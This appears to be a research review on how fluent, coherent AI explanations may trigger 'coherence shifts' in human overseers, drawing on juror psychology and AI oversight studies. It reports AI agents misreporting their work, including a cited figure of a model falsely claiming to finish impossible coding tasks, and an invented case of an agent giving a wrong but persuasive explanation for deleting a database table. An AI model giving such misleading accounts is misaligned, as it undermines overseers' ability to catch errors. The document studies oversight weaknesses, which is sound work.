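# How fluent AI explanations may shift the way human overseers weigh evidence

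## Human overseers, AI explanations and the question of coherence shifts

Human overseers check artificial intelligence (AI) systems by rating a model's answers, auditing what it has produced, and approving or refusing the actions it proposes. They often read the model's own explanation before they judge its output. Psychologists who study jurors have found that people deciding a complicated case undergo "coherence shifts", in which they change their ratings of the evidence as they go, without noticing, until it fits the verdict they are moving towards. Whether a well-written AI explanation sets off the same process in an overseer is an open question. It matters because an overseer who has unknowingly re-rated the evidence will still believe they have checked it.

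### Where human judgment enters

Some of the judging happens during training, when developers show people a model's outputs, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model towards the preferred ones. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The preferences are an imperfect measure of quality. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list some known distortions in their workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*: irrelevant alternatives shift people's choices, anchors skew their numerical estimates, and people stop searching once they have found something good enough. They argue that the same distortions contaminate the feedback that trains production AI systems.

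Overseers also audit finished work, for example in AI control, a field that designs safeguards on the assumption that a model may be working against its operators. Automated filters pick out suspicious activity, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, expects any costly response to ultimately need a person's confirmation. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, an undated research agenda, describes auditors reviewing a stream of material that is nearly all harmless, often in code they have never seen before.

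An audit that checks only the final answer can pass bad work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a case from a computational biology laboratory, where researchers asked an AI agent to compare the speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent's figures fell within the accepted tolerance. The researchers discovered only by checking its steps that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

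Approval comes earlier, before the agent acts. An agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, may stop and ask permission to delete a file or run a command. Software developers now handle many of these requests. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and divided their supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand and updating reusable guidance. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that a proper approval requires assessing each step as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan and anticipating side effects. In practice the requests come so often that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

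### Why AISI treats human error as an alignment problem

A stray bad rating does little harm because errors in different directions tend to cancel out across many raters, but the model learns the errors that most raters make in the same direction. AISI therefore counts systematic human error as part of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people want. Its agenda describes a hard case in which the model has more knowledge of the task than its raters do, the real quality of its outputs can't be seen at a glance, and the raters' judgments still steer the training. AISI lists prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible sources of error, but it does not single out coherence shifts.

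*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can concentrate the errors that human raters miss. When raters notice a mistake, they mark the output down, and training makes mistakes of that sort rarer. A mistake they overlook earns the same reward as correct work. After enough training, the remaining mistakes are mostly the ones raters are least likely to catch. The paper's argument concerns AI agents that do alignment research, but the mechanism requires only that human approval serve as a reward. If coherent explanations lead raters to overlook errors, then training on those raters' approval will favour models that write coherent explanations for wrong answers.

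Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, make the general case. Human judgments shape a model at every stage, from the choice of training data to the supervision of the finished system, and yet researchers have hardly examined the psychology of those judgments. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- biased and context-sensitive judgement;
- plural and contested values, so that raters may disagree without either being mistaken;
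- limited attention and throughput, since people can read only so much;
- limited counterfactual reasoning, or difficulty in working out what would have happened otherwise;
- expertise-limited verification, where the work lies beyond what the overseer could check unaided.

A coherence shift would count as biased judgement, but at least two of the other bottlenecks could contribute to it. An overseer who cannot interpret a log file unaided must rely mostly on the explanation. Questioning a tidy explanation also requires counterfactual reasoning, because the overseer has to ask what else could have produced the same evidence.

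### What overseers read

The overseer starts with the model's answer or proposed action. They may also see a reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, and many tools add a summary of the work. A model can also give its reasons afterwards, if someone asks. Here, "explanation" means any text from a model that gives reasons for its answer or action, whether or not those reasons produced it.

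Few people read everything that agents write as they work. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 and found that most never set out to read an agent's reasoning while it worked. When they reviewed the result, they relied on the agent's plan, which they treated as an accurate guide to what it had done. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so some of these habits may be specific to that company. Still, the findings suggest that a short, readable text is more likely to shape an overseer's judgment than a complete record is.

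An AI explanation can be fluent, coherent or faithful, and people easily confuse these qualities with truth. Fluency is how easily a person reads and understands the explanation. Coherence is how well a set of beliefs, or the statements that express them, fit and support one another. A faithful explanation reports what led the model to its answer. None of these qualities makes the answer right, because statements can support one another and all be mistaken, and even a faithful explanation may accurately report a bad reason.

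An example from Passi and Singh's laboratory shows how a result can be coherent but wrong. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label in a video by one frame. The code still runs without errors, and the curves rise and fall roughly where they should, so nothing in the plot looks out of place.

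People take good writing as a sign of good content. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users treated the fluent style of ChatGPT's responses, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Agents' accounts of their own work can also be plainly false. Bowkis and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

### A database change

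In an invented case, a coding agent at an online shop proposes deleting a database table of old customer addresses on the grounds that no program uses it any longer. An overseer must approve or reject the change. The danger is real, since Dhanorkar and colleagues mention incidents in which the software company Replit's coding agent erased databases. The overseer has six pieces of evidence and an explanation from the agent that ties them together.

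| Evidence | What the overseer can see | The agent's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | All automated tests pass | No program depends on the table |
| Log entry | Some program read the table eleven days ago | That was the old billing system's last run before the shop switched it off |
| Colleague's comment | "I think billing stopped using this about a week ago" | Billing has moved to the new system |
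| Past incident | A similar deletion stopped invoicing for an afternoon last year | Nobody had run tests that time |
| Permission setting | The agent's account may delete tables | The team granted this for clean-up work of exactly this kind |
| Backup record | Last night's backup finished, but nobody has tried to restore it | The team can undo the change if need be |

Each line of the explanation is plausible and the lines support one another, but the explanation is wrong. A monthly tax report, which the tests do not cover, still reads the table and left the log entry. The overseer should therefore reject the change.

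### From explanation to missed error

A coherence shift is a change in how someone rates separate pieces of evidence, so that they fit the conclusion that person is reaching. It differs from revising a rating because of new information. If the agent had proved that the log entry came from the old billing system, the overseer would have a good reason to worry less about it. But the explanation contains no information on whether the backup will restore. If the overseer rates the backup as more dependable after reading the explanation, only because approval now looks like the right decision, that change is a coherence shift.

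The hypothesis is that a fluent, coherent explanation sets off or strengthens such shifts, and that they end in missed errors. In the database case the chain would run like this:

1. The overseer takes a story from the explanation: the shop retired its old billing system and the table is a leftover.
2. The overseer re-rates the evidence to fit. The log entry, at first a reason to stop, becomes a harmless trace of the old system's last run.
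3. The change spreads to linked beliefs. The colleague now seems well informed, last year's incident seems less relevant, and the agent itself may seem more trustworthy.
4. Confidence rises, because six pieces of evidence appear to point the same way. Where accuracy has not risen to match, this is confidence inflation.
5. The overseer approves the change and misses the error.

Each step described here, from the story to the rise in confidence, rests on juror research. Psychologists have documented that jurors arrange evidence into a causal story. They have also found that people re-rate the evidence in a legal case as they move toward a verdict, that related beliefs change too, and that confidence rises along the way. None of that research involved AI systems, and an overseer's position differs from a juror's. Jurors hear two opposed sides and put the story together themselves, whereas the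 overseer receives a finished story from the system whose work is in question. A finished story might change how the overseer rates the evidence more than a self-made one would. It might also lead the overseer to skip weighing the evidence, in which case there would be no shift to find. Overseers can also check the story themselves, for instance by searching the shop's code for the name of the table, which jurors cannot do.

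AI studies mostly provide evidence about errors that overseers miss. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 items from eight datasets relevant to AI safety, some with AI help and some without. One form of help was a list of up to three candidate answers from a version of Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short rationale. In the other, Google's Gemini broke the task into subtasks and filled in most of the answers itself. The researchers took the most common answer of three raters as the human verdict. On items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, the human verdict was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the list of candidates. With Gemini's subtasks, the corresponding figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On items the models got right, help raised human accuracy by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points, respectively.

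This pattern would be expected if AI help causes overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, but it does not prove that AI help is the cause. The available records do not establish that the researchers assigned people to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may account for part of the gap.

Raters saw the candidate answers in random order, without the model's ranking or confidence. When the top-ranked candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a dataset about detecting lies by language models, and 16% on one about emotional intelligence in conversation. Random guessing would have done better, since there were at most three candidates. Something drew raters to the top-ranked candidate even though they could not see the ranking. The rationales may have persuaded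 them, or people and models may find the same wrong answers attractive, with or without a rationale. Shi and colleagues recorded answers and confidence but did not ask raters how they weighed each piece of evidence, so the results are equally consistent with a coherence shift and with raters simply trusting the model.

The same experiment provides only weak evidence about confidence. Raters who worked through the subtasks reported higher confidence than unassisted raters, but the accuracy of the human verdict also rose, from 62.5% to 64.5%, so the extra confidence may have been partly justified. This matters because one of the questions on AISI's agenda is whether trainers could improve alignment by giving confident ratings more weight. Doing so would help if confidence tracks accuracy, but if coherent explanations inflate confidence, it would give the most influence to the raters whom the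 explanations had misled.

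## How jurors turn evidence into a story

The American psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the theory behind the first step of that chain, in which the overseer takes a story from the explanation. According to their story model, jurors arrange the evidence into a causal story and choose the verdict that matches it. The Open University's *Jury decision making* describes this as the most popular psychological theory of how juries decide.

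Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, propose that a verdict rests on the juror's own summary of the evidence, and only indirectly on the evidence itself. Most mistakes and disagreements should therefore arise while jurors are making sense of the evidence, before they compare verdicts. Trials almost force jurors to summarize, because the evidence can take days to present, witnesses give it out of order, often nobody saw the crucial events, and the meaning of one statement depends on several others. An overseer working through an agent's logs faces similar difficulties.

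### Three stages

Jurors begin by building a story. They combine the testimony with what they know about similar events and what they expect a complete story to contain. Such a story has something that sets events going, goals, actions, consequences, and circumstances, all linked by cause and intention. These expectations help jurors notice when the testimony leaves out a part, which they then infer. A juror may build several stories but usually settles on one.

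In the second stage, jurors learn the verdict categories, which the judge explains at the end of the trial. They hear these abstract definitions once and, on Pennington and Hastie's account, remember each verdict as a list of required features, such as who did it, in what state of mind and in what circumstances. Their existing beliefs about crimes can interfere with this learning. Hastie and Pennington's *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* gives the example of kidnapping, which many jurors picture as a child taken for ransom. Jurors convict less often in cases that meet the legal definition but don't fit that picture.

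Finally, jurors match the story to a verdict. If a man in the story was "pinned against a wall", they must decide whether that counts as being "unable to escape", which self-defence may require. If the story leaves any required feature in reasonable doubt, they should find the defendant not guilty. The matching can go wrong even when the story is sound. In one study, mock jurors (people who judge a case for research) learned that self-defence required a man to "exhaust all means to avoid combat". They often misunderstood this to mean that he had lost the right to defend himself because he should never have been at the scene.

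In the database case, the two verdicts are approval and rejection. Approval might require that no program needs the table and that the team can restore it if something goes wrong. The agent's explanation has a statement matching each requirement. But an overseer may have no written list of requirements and no judge to tell them to reject if they have a reasonable doubt.

### What makes a story acceptable

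*The O.J. Simpson Stories* (Hastie and Pennington, 1996) defines five tests that determine whether jurors accept a story and how sure of it they feel. It groups three of them, consistency, plausibility and completeness, as "coherence". Coherence in this sense is a little broader than the fit among a set of beliefs, because plausibility also compares the story with the juror's knowledge of the world.

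| Test | What it asks | The agent's story about the table |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of the evidence does the story account for? | All six pieces |
| Consistency | Does it contradict itself, or evidence the juror believes? | No contradiction that the overseer can see |
| Plausibility | Does it match what usually happens in the world? | Shops do replace billing systems and leave old tables behind |
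| Completeness | Does it have all its parts, joined by motives and plans? | It has a cause, a purpose, an action and a way to undo it |
| Uniqueness | Is it the only coherent story available? | Yes, until somebody thinks of the tax report |

None of these tests measures truth directly. Completeness and freedom from self-contradiction depend only on the story itself, so a work of fiction can have both. Coverage and consistency with the evidence compare the story with the evidence, so they indicate truth only as far as the evidence is sound. Plausibility depends on the juror's experience. Hastie and Pennington use it to interpret the 1995 murder trial of the former American football star O.J. Simpson, whose lawyers argued that a racist detective had planted evidence. They suggest that Black jurors found this story more plausible than white jurors would have, because Black jurors knew of more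 cases of police misconduct. They acknowledge that this is an interpretation after the event, but it shows how the same story can seem plausible to one person and not to another.

In the model, the uniqueness test depends on which rival stories a juror happens to think of. It could be a strong test of truth if jurors searched hard for rivals. In the database case, the false story and the true one, in which the tax report left the log entry, pass the other four tests equally well. The overseer can tell them apart only by thinking of the true story and checking it.

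Legal scholars have worried that these tests have little to do with truth. Griffin (2013) argues in *Narrative, Truth, and Trial* that stories persuade through their form more than their accuracy, and that people expect every detail in a story to mean something. One example is a businessman who insured his partner's life shortly before the partner's murder. In a thriller the policy would point to the killer, but business partners often insure each other. The agent's permission to delete tables may similarly be a default setting that nobody thought about, yet in the explanation it becomes part of the team's plan.

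Griffin also cites a counterargument from the legal scholar Dan Simon that truthful evidence is more likely than untruthful evidence to make a good narrative. If so, a good story is some evidence of truth. The connection may be weaker for AI explanations, since a language model can write a tidy account whether or not the facts support it.

### Interviews and a memory test

In their first major test, *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986), Pennington and Hastie recruited people from jury pools, had each of them decide a murder case alone, and interviewed them about it. The participants summarised the evidence as stories rather than, for instance, lists of arguments for and against. Those who chose different verdicts told different stories, but they did not differ systematically in how they understood the verdicts or in the standards they applied. The disagreement therefore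 seemed to lie in the first stage, building the story.

Asking someone to explain a decision invites a story, so interviews can't show that people form stories unprompted, let alone that stories cause verdicts. Pennington and Hastie therefore used a memory test. After choosing a verdict, mock jurors read a set of sentences and said which had been in the trial evidence. They were more likely to say a sentence had been in the evidence if it belonged to the story that went with their verdict, whether or not it had actually appeared there. This suggests that people build stories without being asked, though the jurors might still have chosen a verdict first and built the story afterwards to justify it.

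### The same evidence in two orders

To test whether stories affect verdicts, the researchers varied how easily people could build a story while keeping the evidence the same. In an experiment they reported in 1987 and published in full in 1988, 130 college students listened to a recorded summary of a real murder trial, *Commonwealth v. Johnson*, with 50 statements for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence. Each side's statements came either in story order, the sequence of the original events, or in witness order, the sequence of testimony at the trial. The students then chose between murder and not guilty, and rated their confidence and the strength of each side's case.

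| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecution in story order** | 59% guilty | 78% guilty |
| **Prosecution in witness order** | 31% guilty | 63% guilty |

The conviction rate was 47 percentage points higher when only the prosecution used story order than when only the defence did. When both sides used the same order, the advantage largely cancelled out, with conviction rates of 59% and 63%. Story order helped each side regardless of which order the other side used.

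Students also rated a case as stronger when they heard its evidence in story order, and their rating of one side depended on the order of the other side's evidence as well. Pennington and Hastie take this dependence as support for uniqueness, since a story seems stronger when the competing story is hard to construct.

The confidence ratings are harder to explain. Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident than the rest, whichever verdict they chose. Under the uniqueness test, they should have been less confident, because two good stories should leave a juror less sure of either. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted the result, but they read it as further evidence that the strength of the alternative story matters. It could also mean that people feel more confident when the whole case is easy to follow.

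This is the best evidence that a story helps to cause a verdict, because only the order of the statements changed. But it can't separate fluency from coherence, since evidence in story order is both easier to follow and easier to join into a causal account. Better memory is an unlikely explanation. In a later experiment, Pennington and Hastie again changed verdicts by making stories easier or harder to build, and participants remembered the evidence equally well in every condition. The earlier experiment also doesn't demonstrate a coherence shift, because the students rated each side's case as a whole rather than rating separate pieces of evidence as a verdict emerged.

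### Limits and rival accounts

Most of this research used mock jurors in criminal cases, so no defendant's freedom depended on the result. The order experiment used students and a single trial. Hastie and Pennington say that they had not studied extremely violent crimes or cases with racial or political overtones, and that a few participants did not go through every stage. The model also describes jurors individually, before they deliberate. Lempert (1991) wrote in *Telling Tales in Court* that he knew of no systematic study of whether juries try to agree on a shared story during deliberation. That gap matters less for oversight, where one person often approves a change alone.

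Later work on civil cases suggests that the first stage is better supported than the last. In *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, Hastie (1999) asked 20 students to think aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a chronological story, three worked through the legal requirements, and two did neither. Only one student fully considered every requirement in the judge's instructions.

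Other psychologists describe jurors as adding up the evidence. In some models, a juror takes a weighted average of the items. In Bayesian models, the juror starts with a probability of guilt and revises it according to how much more likely each item would be if the defendant were guilty than if he were innocent. Hastie accepts that these models can describe the overall pattern of judgments, and says that averaging has done better than Bayesian updating in experiments with jurors. But he objects that they leave out how people understand the evidence. Pennington and Hastie, in Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993), are more willing to accept these models when someone judges a few independent items on a single known scale. They also don't expect experts to build a story when they recognise a familiar pattern at once.

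Which account fits best seems to depend on when people give their judgment. In experiments from 1992, Pennington and Hastie found that people who made one judgment at the end of a case behaved as the story model predicts, while those who gave a judgment after each block of evidence came closer to adding up the evidence. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, reached a similar conclusion after testing 159 participants on a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British mother whose murder convictions the courts later overturned. Among participants who judged every item as it arrived, the average final probability of guilt was 67% if the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% if the defence's did. The order of the two sides made no reliable difference among participants who judged each side's evidence as a set.

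Qiao and Lagnado also calculated what each participant's own answers implied under Bayes' rule. When people judged the evidence item by item, their judgments generally matched the calculation. People who judged it in sets and heard the defence last put the probability of guilt at 50% on average, although their own answers implied 63%. The researchers did not design the study to decide between the two theories, and varied which side came last, not how easily either side's evidence formed a story. Still, their results make it unlikely that people always reason in stories. An overseer who reads everything and then gives a single approval works in conditions closer to those in which the story model does well.

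Another criticism of the story model, made in *Consistency and credibility in legal reasoning*, is that it does not explain how people decide whether to believe a witness. In one of the paper's experiments, the consistency of the testimony affected judgments of both guilt and credibility, while the defendant's previous convictions affected neither. Hastie and Pennington themselves warn that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of sources when a story is consistent and plausible. This tendency could be a serious weakness for an overseer, because the source of the story is the system under review.

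### A built story and a supplied one

Jurors also hear stories from lawyers, starting with the opening statements, and these stories can change verdicts. In an unpublished study that Hastie reports, 75% of mock jurors convicted when an opening statement introduced the prosecution's story, compared with 40% when it introduced the defence's. None of these experiments compared people who built a story with people who were given the same one, so any claim about which would affect an overseer more is an inference.

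A supplied story may have more influence. If putting the evidence in a convenient order can change verdicts, ordering and connecting all of it for the reader might change them further. The overseer's position also resembles the condition with the 78% conviction rate, because the case for approval arrives as a story while the case against it is scattered across a log entry, an old incident and an untested backup. Building a story takes effort and many inferences, some of which might expose a problem. Someone who had to explain the log entry unaided would have to ask which program read the table eleven days ago, but an overseer who reads the agent's explanation gets an answer before asking.

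There are also reasons to expect less influence. People may be less attached to connections they did not work out themselves. Griffin notes that jurors are good at discounting witnesses whose stories are too tidy, and an overseer who remembers that the agent is describing its own work might do the same. A detailed story also gives a critic more to attack. In the Simpson trial, the prosecution committed itself early to a detailed account of the investigation, and the defence then found many small inconsistencies in it. The agent has likewise claimed that no program depends on the table, which a single counterexample would refute.

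Hastie and Pennington observed four trial judges deciding two of their cases, and noticed that the judges spent more time than jurors on the credibility of witnesses and the strength of each inference. In routine cases, the judges also tended to decide by recalling a similar earlier case. An experienced overseer might likewise question the agent's account of the log entry, or might approve the action because it resembles earlier routine clean-ups.

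The juror research gives more reason to expect a supplied story to sway overseers' approvals than to expect overseers to resist it. It provides much less evidence of how that would happen, and the story model does not cover an overseer who approves without weighing the evidence.

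## How ratings of evidence move towards an emerging verdict

To detect a coherence shift, people must rate each piece of evidence separately, first before they know what they will have to decide and again while they are deciding. Pennington and Hastie's order experiment could not reveal a shift because it did not collect both sets of ratings. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, collected both from students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played a judge.

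### The Quest case

The students read about an invented libel suit. Quest, a software company, was in financial trouble, and a dissatisfied shareholder named Jack Smith posted a negative message about its prospects on an online bulletin board for investors. The share price collapsed and Quest went bankrupt. It later emerged that the company had been secretly developing a product that might have saved it. The two sides accepted these facts but disagreed on six points.

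| Point of dispute | Quest's argument | Smith's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The message was unfounded | It was well founded |
| Cause | The message brought the company down | Bad management did |
| Motive | Smith was vindictive | He wanted to protect other investors |
| Regulation | Smith broke a company rule about notifying management first | He complied with the rule |
| Speech | Society benefits from regulating speech on the internet | Society benefits from free speech there |
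| Analogy | The internet is like a newspaper, which libel law covers | It is like a telephone system, which libel law does not cover |

Before the students had heard of Quest or Smith, they rated statements about the same six matters from -5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements concerned other companies and investors in short, unrelated scenarios, and others concerned general policy questions. After a few minutes on an unrelated reasoning task, the students read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. Holyoak and Simon converted the ratings so that positive numbers favoured Quest and negative numbers favoured Smith.

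The researchers analysed ratings from 48 of the 54 students in Experiment 1, of whom 26 found for Quest and 22 for Smith. In the first round, the students who would later find for Quest averaged 0.37 and those who would find for Smith averaged -0.20, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and -1.56. Ratings of all six points moved towards the verdict. Each group moved by little more than one unit on the scale on average, but most students had started close to neutral, so this was enough to turn mixed, weak opinions into a case for one side.

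The two analogies show the change most clearly. At first, both groups mildly agreed that the internet resembles a newspaper and that it resembles a telephone system. Although everyone had read the same arguments for both comparisons, by the end Quest's supporters accepted the newspaper comparison and rejected the telephone one, while Smith's supporters did the reverse.

Only one question in the first round predicted the verdict. Students who later found for Quest were more willing to have the law regulate communication over the internet, with an average rating of 1.96, compared with -1.09 for students who later found for Smith. Holyoak and Simon suggest that this opinion started the later shift for some students. If so, a leaning on one issue may be enough to start shifting the ratings of all the others.

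Some re-rating is sensible, since a student who decides that Smith's message was true has a reason to blame Quest's managers for the bankruptcy. By the standard that Simon and Read (2023) offer in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, the rating of an item should change only if something logically relevant to it changes. The shifts on free speech and on the analogies are hard to defend by this standard, because whether Smith libelled a company has no bearing on what the internet resembles.

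### Before the verdict or after it

People might also re-rate the evidence only after deciding, to justify the decision to themselves. In his theory of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger argued that people start to re-evaluate their options once they have committed to one. In that case, the new ratings would come too late to affect the verdict.

Holyoak and Simon tested this by giving 30 of the 54 students an extra round of ratings. They told these students to delay their verdict because another judge was about to issue a highly relevant ruling in a related case. In the meantime, the students stated a preliminary leaning and rated the arguments. The researchers then announced that the other judge would not be ruling, and asked for a final verdict and a third set of ratings. The ratings had already shifted by the second round and did not change reliably afterwards, so most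 of the shift came before the final verdict.

Six of the 30 changed sides between the leaning and the verdict, which suggests that a leaning was not always a firm decision. The researchers left these six out of the main analysis because their ratings followed a different pattern. Leaving them out could make the rest look more coherent than students in general, but the 24 students who took no interim test shifted just as much, and the researchers excluded none of them. Three of the six switched to Quest and changed their ratings to match. The other three switched to Smith, but their final ratings still favoured Quest, so a verdict can conflict with the ratings behind it. Six people are too few to support a broader conclusion.

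Stating a leaning may itself be a kind of commitment. Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, therefore repeated the experiment with 50 students, half of whom rated the arguments before being asked which way they leaned. The researchers also gave students a stronger reason to wait, warning that a ruling inconsistent with the prominent Judge Brown's would confuse the law and embarrass the young judge whom the student was playing. The ratings still shifted by the interim test, and they shifted as much among students who had not yet stated a leaning as among those who had.

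### Only reading

These students still knew that they would have to decide. In their next experiment, Simon and colleagues removed that expectation by telling 125 students that the study was about memory and asking them to remember the main ideas of the arguments. In a third experiment, they randomly assigned 166 students to three groups. The first expected to judge the case, the second expected a better-informed student to describe the whole case to them later, and the third expected to explain the arguments to someone else. All the students rated the arguments after reading, and the researchers then asked them for a verdict.

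The table shows the gap between the average ratings given by people who eventually found for Quest and by those who eventually found for Smith. It leaves out the few who changed sides.

| What the students were doing | Before the case | After reading | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a decision | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Memorising the case | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Preparing to judge, to hear more or to explain | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

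Most of the change had happened by the time the students finished reading, whatever they thought they were reading for. In the third experiment, the shift did not differ significantly between the three groups. A separate group of 25 students answered the first-round questions twice without seeing the case, and their ratings did not shift, so repeating the questions did not cause the change.

These results suggest that overseers may start weighing the evidence while reading an agent's explanation, even if they mean only to understand it first and have put off the decision.

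These results may not fully apply to overseers, for two reasons. The students spent 20 to 30 minutes on three dense pages containing twelve arguments, and Simon and colleagues suspect that this effort explains why the instructions made so little difference. An overseer who glances at a summary might not think about it enough for their ratings of the evidence to shift. The students also read both sides, and their verdicts split fairly evenly, so reading the material triggered the shift but did not determine its direction. An AI explanation usually supports one answer, so it might also determine the direction, but these experiments did not test one-sided material.

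### Misremembered ratings

People who had changed their ratings also had trouble remembering their original ones. In Experiment 2, Holyoak and Simon spread the procedure over three weekly sessions with 19 students, using a shortened case that left out the dispute over the company rule. The students rated the scenarios in the first week, then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments in the second. Ratings still shifted despite the longer gap. They started at about -0.3 in both groups, then rose to 0.94 among Quest's supporters and fell to -1.03 among Smith's.

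In the third week, the researchers asked the students to write down the ratings they had originally given, even if their opinions had since changed. Quest's supporters remembered their average position almost exactly, at -0.36 against an actual -0.34. Smith's supporters remembered theirs as -1.32, which was further towards Smith's side than the actual -0.30. With so few students, the difference between the groups' memories was only a trend (p = .07).

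A larger experiment on the same case left about half an hour between the original ratings and the memory test. This time both groups' memories of their ratings had moved towards their verdicts, and the effect was statistically reliable. Quest's supporters remembered an average of 0.16 when the true figure was -0.10, and Smith's supporters remembered -0.81 when it was -0.34. The students recalled roughly a blend of their first ratings and their latest ones.

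These memory errors are the best evidence in the Quest experiments that people do not notice their ratings changing. They also make it risky to rely on overseers' answers about whether an explanation changed their minds. An overseer who was worried about the log entry before reading the explanation may sincerely report that the entry never seemed important. Ratings written down before the overseer reads the explanation would be a safer record.

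### Starting from a conclusion

Students who chose different verdicts may have rated the arguments differently because each found some arguments more convincing in the context of the case, and then chose the verdict that followed from them. To show that a conclusion can change the ratings, researchers have to supply the conclusion, or at least push people towards one. Holyoak and Simon's larger experiment pushed people towards a verdict by changing Smith's personal history, and this moved ratings on points that had little to do with his character.

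Simon, Snow and Read (2004), in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, went further and assigned people a verdict. *Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2012) describes the set-up. Participants played a law student working for a retired judge who arbitrated labour disputes. The researchers told them that the judge had already decided the case and that they would later help draft the opinion. After reading the evidence, they gave their own verdicts. The assigned verdict strongly affected how they evaluated the evidence, and their own verdicts leaned towards it too.

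Of all the juror studies, this one comes closest to the situation of an overseer who receives a conclusion along with the evidence. An important difference is that, on Engel and Glöckner's account, the participants did not know what the judge had decided. If that is right, the side they had to support gave them no information about the merits of the case, and they had no good reason to let it affect their ratings. An AI model's answer does carry some information, at least when the model is usually right, so an overseer can reasonably move some way towards it. The study shows that a conclusion can shift ratings without being evidence of anything, but it can't show how much of an overseer's shift would be unjustified.

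The other studies in the series tested how stable the pattern is. Simon, Snow and Read changed the strength of the evidence in one study and the standard of proof in another. Both changes altered how many people chose each verdict, but not the pattern of coherence shifts. When participants changed their preferred verdict, their evaluation of the facts changed to fit the new one. The three students in the Quest experiment who switched to Smith without re-rating the arguments may therefore have been exceptions.

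Engel and Glöckner asked whether people can correct the bias when they have a reason to. They gave 149 students in Bonn a version of the case that Simon, Snow and Read had used, in which a company accuses an employee of stealing money from its safe. An eyewitness reported seeing him there, and few people knew the access code, but someone else had seen him shortly after the theft in a place that was hard to reach in time. The researchers assigned each student at random to act as an intern for the prosecution or the defence, with 20 minutes to sketch a pleading. They then ended the role and offered €5, on top of a €12 fee, for correctly predicting how a real court had judged the evidence. (A panel of four German judges had voted three to one to convict.)

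At that point the students were rewarded only for accuracy, but their roles still affected their predictions. Those who had worked for the prosecution were 14 percentage points more likely to predict a conviction, and their average estimate of the probability of guilt was 16 points higher. The bias persisted in a second experiment with a larger reward, and in a third where students had to predict the ruling to prepare for plea bargaining, so a biased prediction would have hurt their own side. Engel and Glöckner conclude that coherence shifts caused the bias, mainly because people played down the evidence against their side.

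Rewarding accuracy did not remove the effect, which is discouraging for oversight. But writing a pleading is a more active task than reading someone else's explanation, and it may create more attachment to a side. Engel and Glöckner also describe a then-unpublished experiment in which people investigated a university cheating case for either the university or the student. Although they were told to be fair and objective, their judgments favoured the side they worked for, and they wanted that side to win. An overseer may have no such preference, or only a mild one, such as wanting to finish the review.

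### Products, forecasts and cities

Separate research on what psychologists call predecisional distortion follows people's ratings as information arrives. In experiments from 1996 and 1998, which Simon and colleagues summarise, J. Edward Russo and colleagues showed people the features of two competing products one at a time and asked how favourable each feature was. A comparison group rated the same features without connecting them to any product. Once people preferred a product, they rated its features more favourably than the comparison group did, and the rival's less favourably. This happened even when the researchers did not ask them to choose.

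Russo's method resembles the position of an overseer who reads the explanation before opening the logs. The overseer already favours one conclusion when the log entry appears, so the entry may look harmless from the start, and the overseer would have no earlier, more worried rating to shift away from. Mock jurors distort incoming evidence in a similar way in civil and criminal cases. *Diverging Decisions?*, a comparison of jury verdict procedures, reports that mock jurors did so even after being warned against it, and were more likely to do so when they were more confident in the verdict they currently favoured.

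People also change how far they trust their sources. *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?* describes research in which participants reassessed the credibility of well-known weather forecasts while making their own judgments. Glöckner and colleagues found such shifts with forecasts and with questions about city sizes, where people rely on a few clues and change their minds about how dependable each one is. In some of these experiments, ratings taken during the judgment had already begun to change. The tasks are much simpler than a trial, so a coherence shift does not seem to need a story or two opposing lawyers. It can also happen with preferences. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) report that people choosing between two job offers came to rate the good points of their chosen offer more highly and its drawbacks as less serious, and did the reverse for the offer they rejected.

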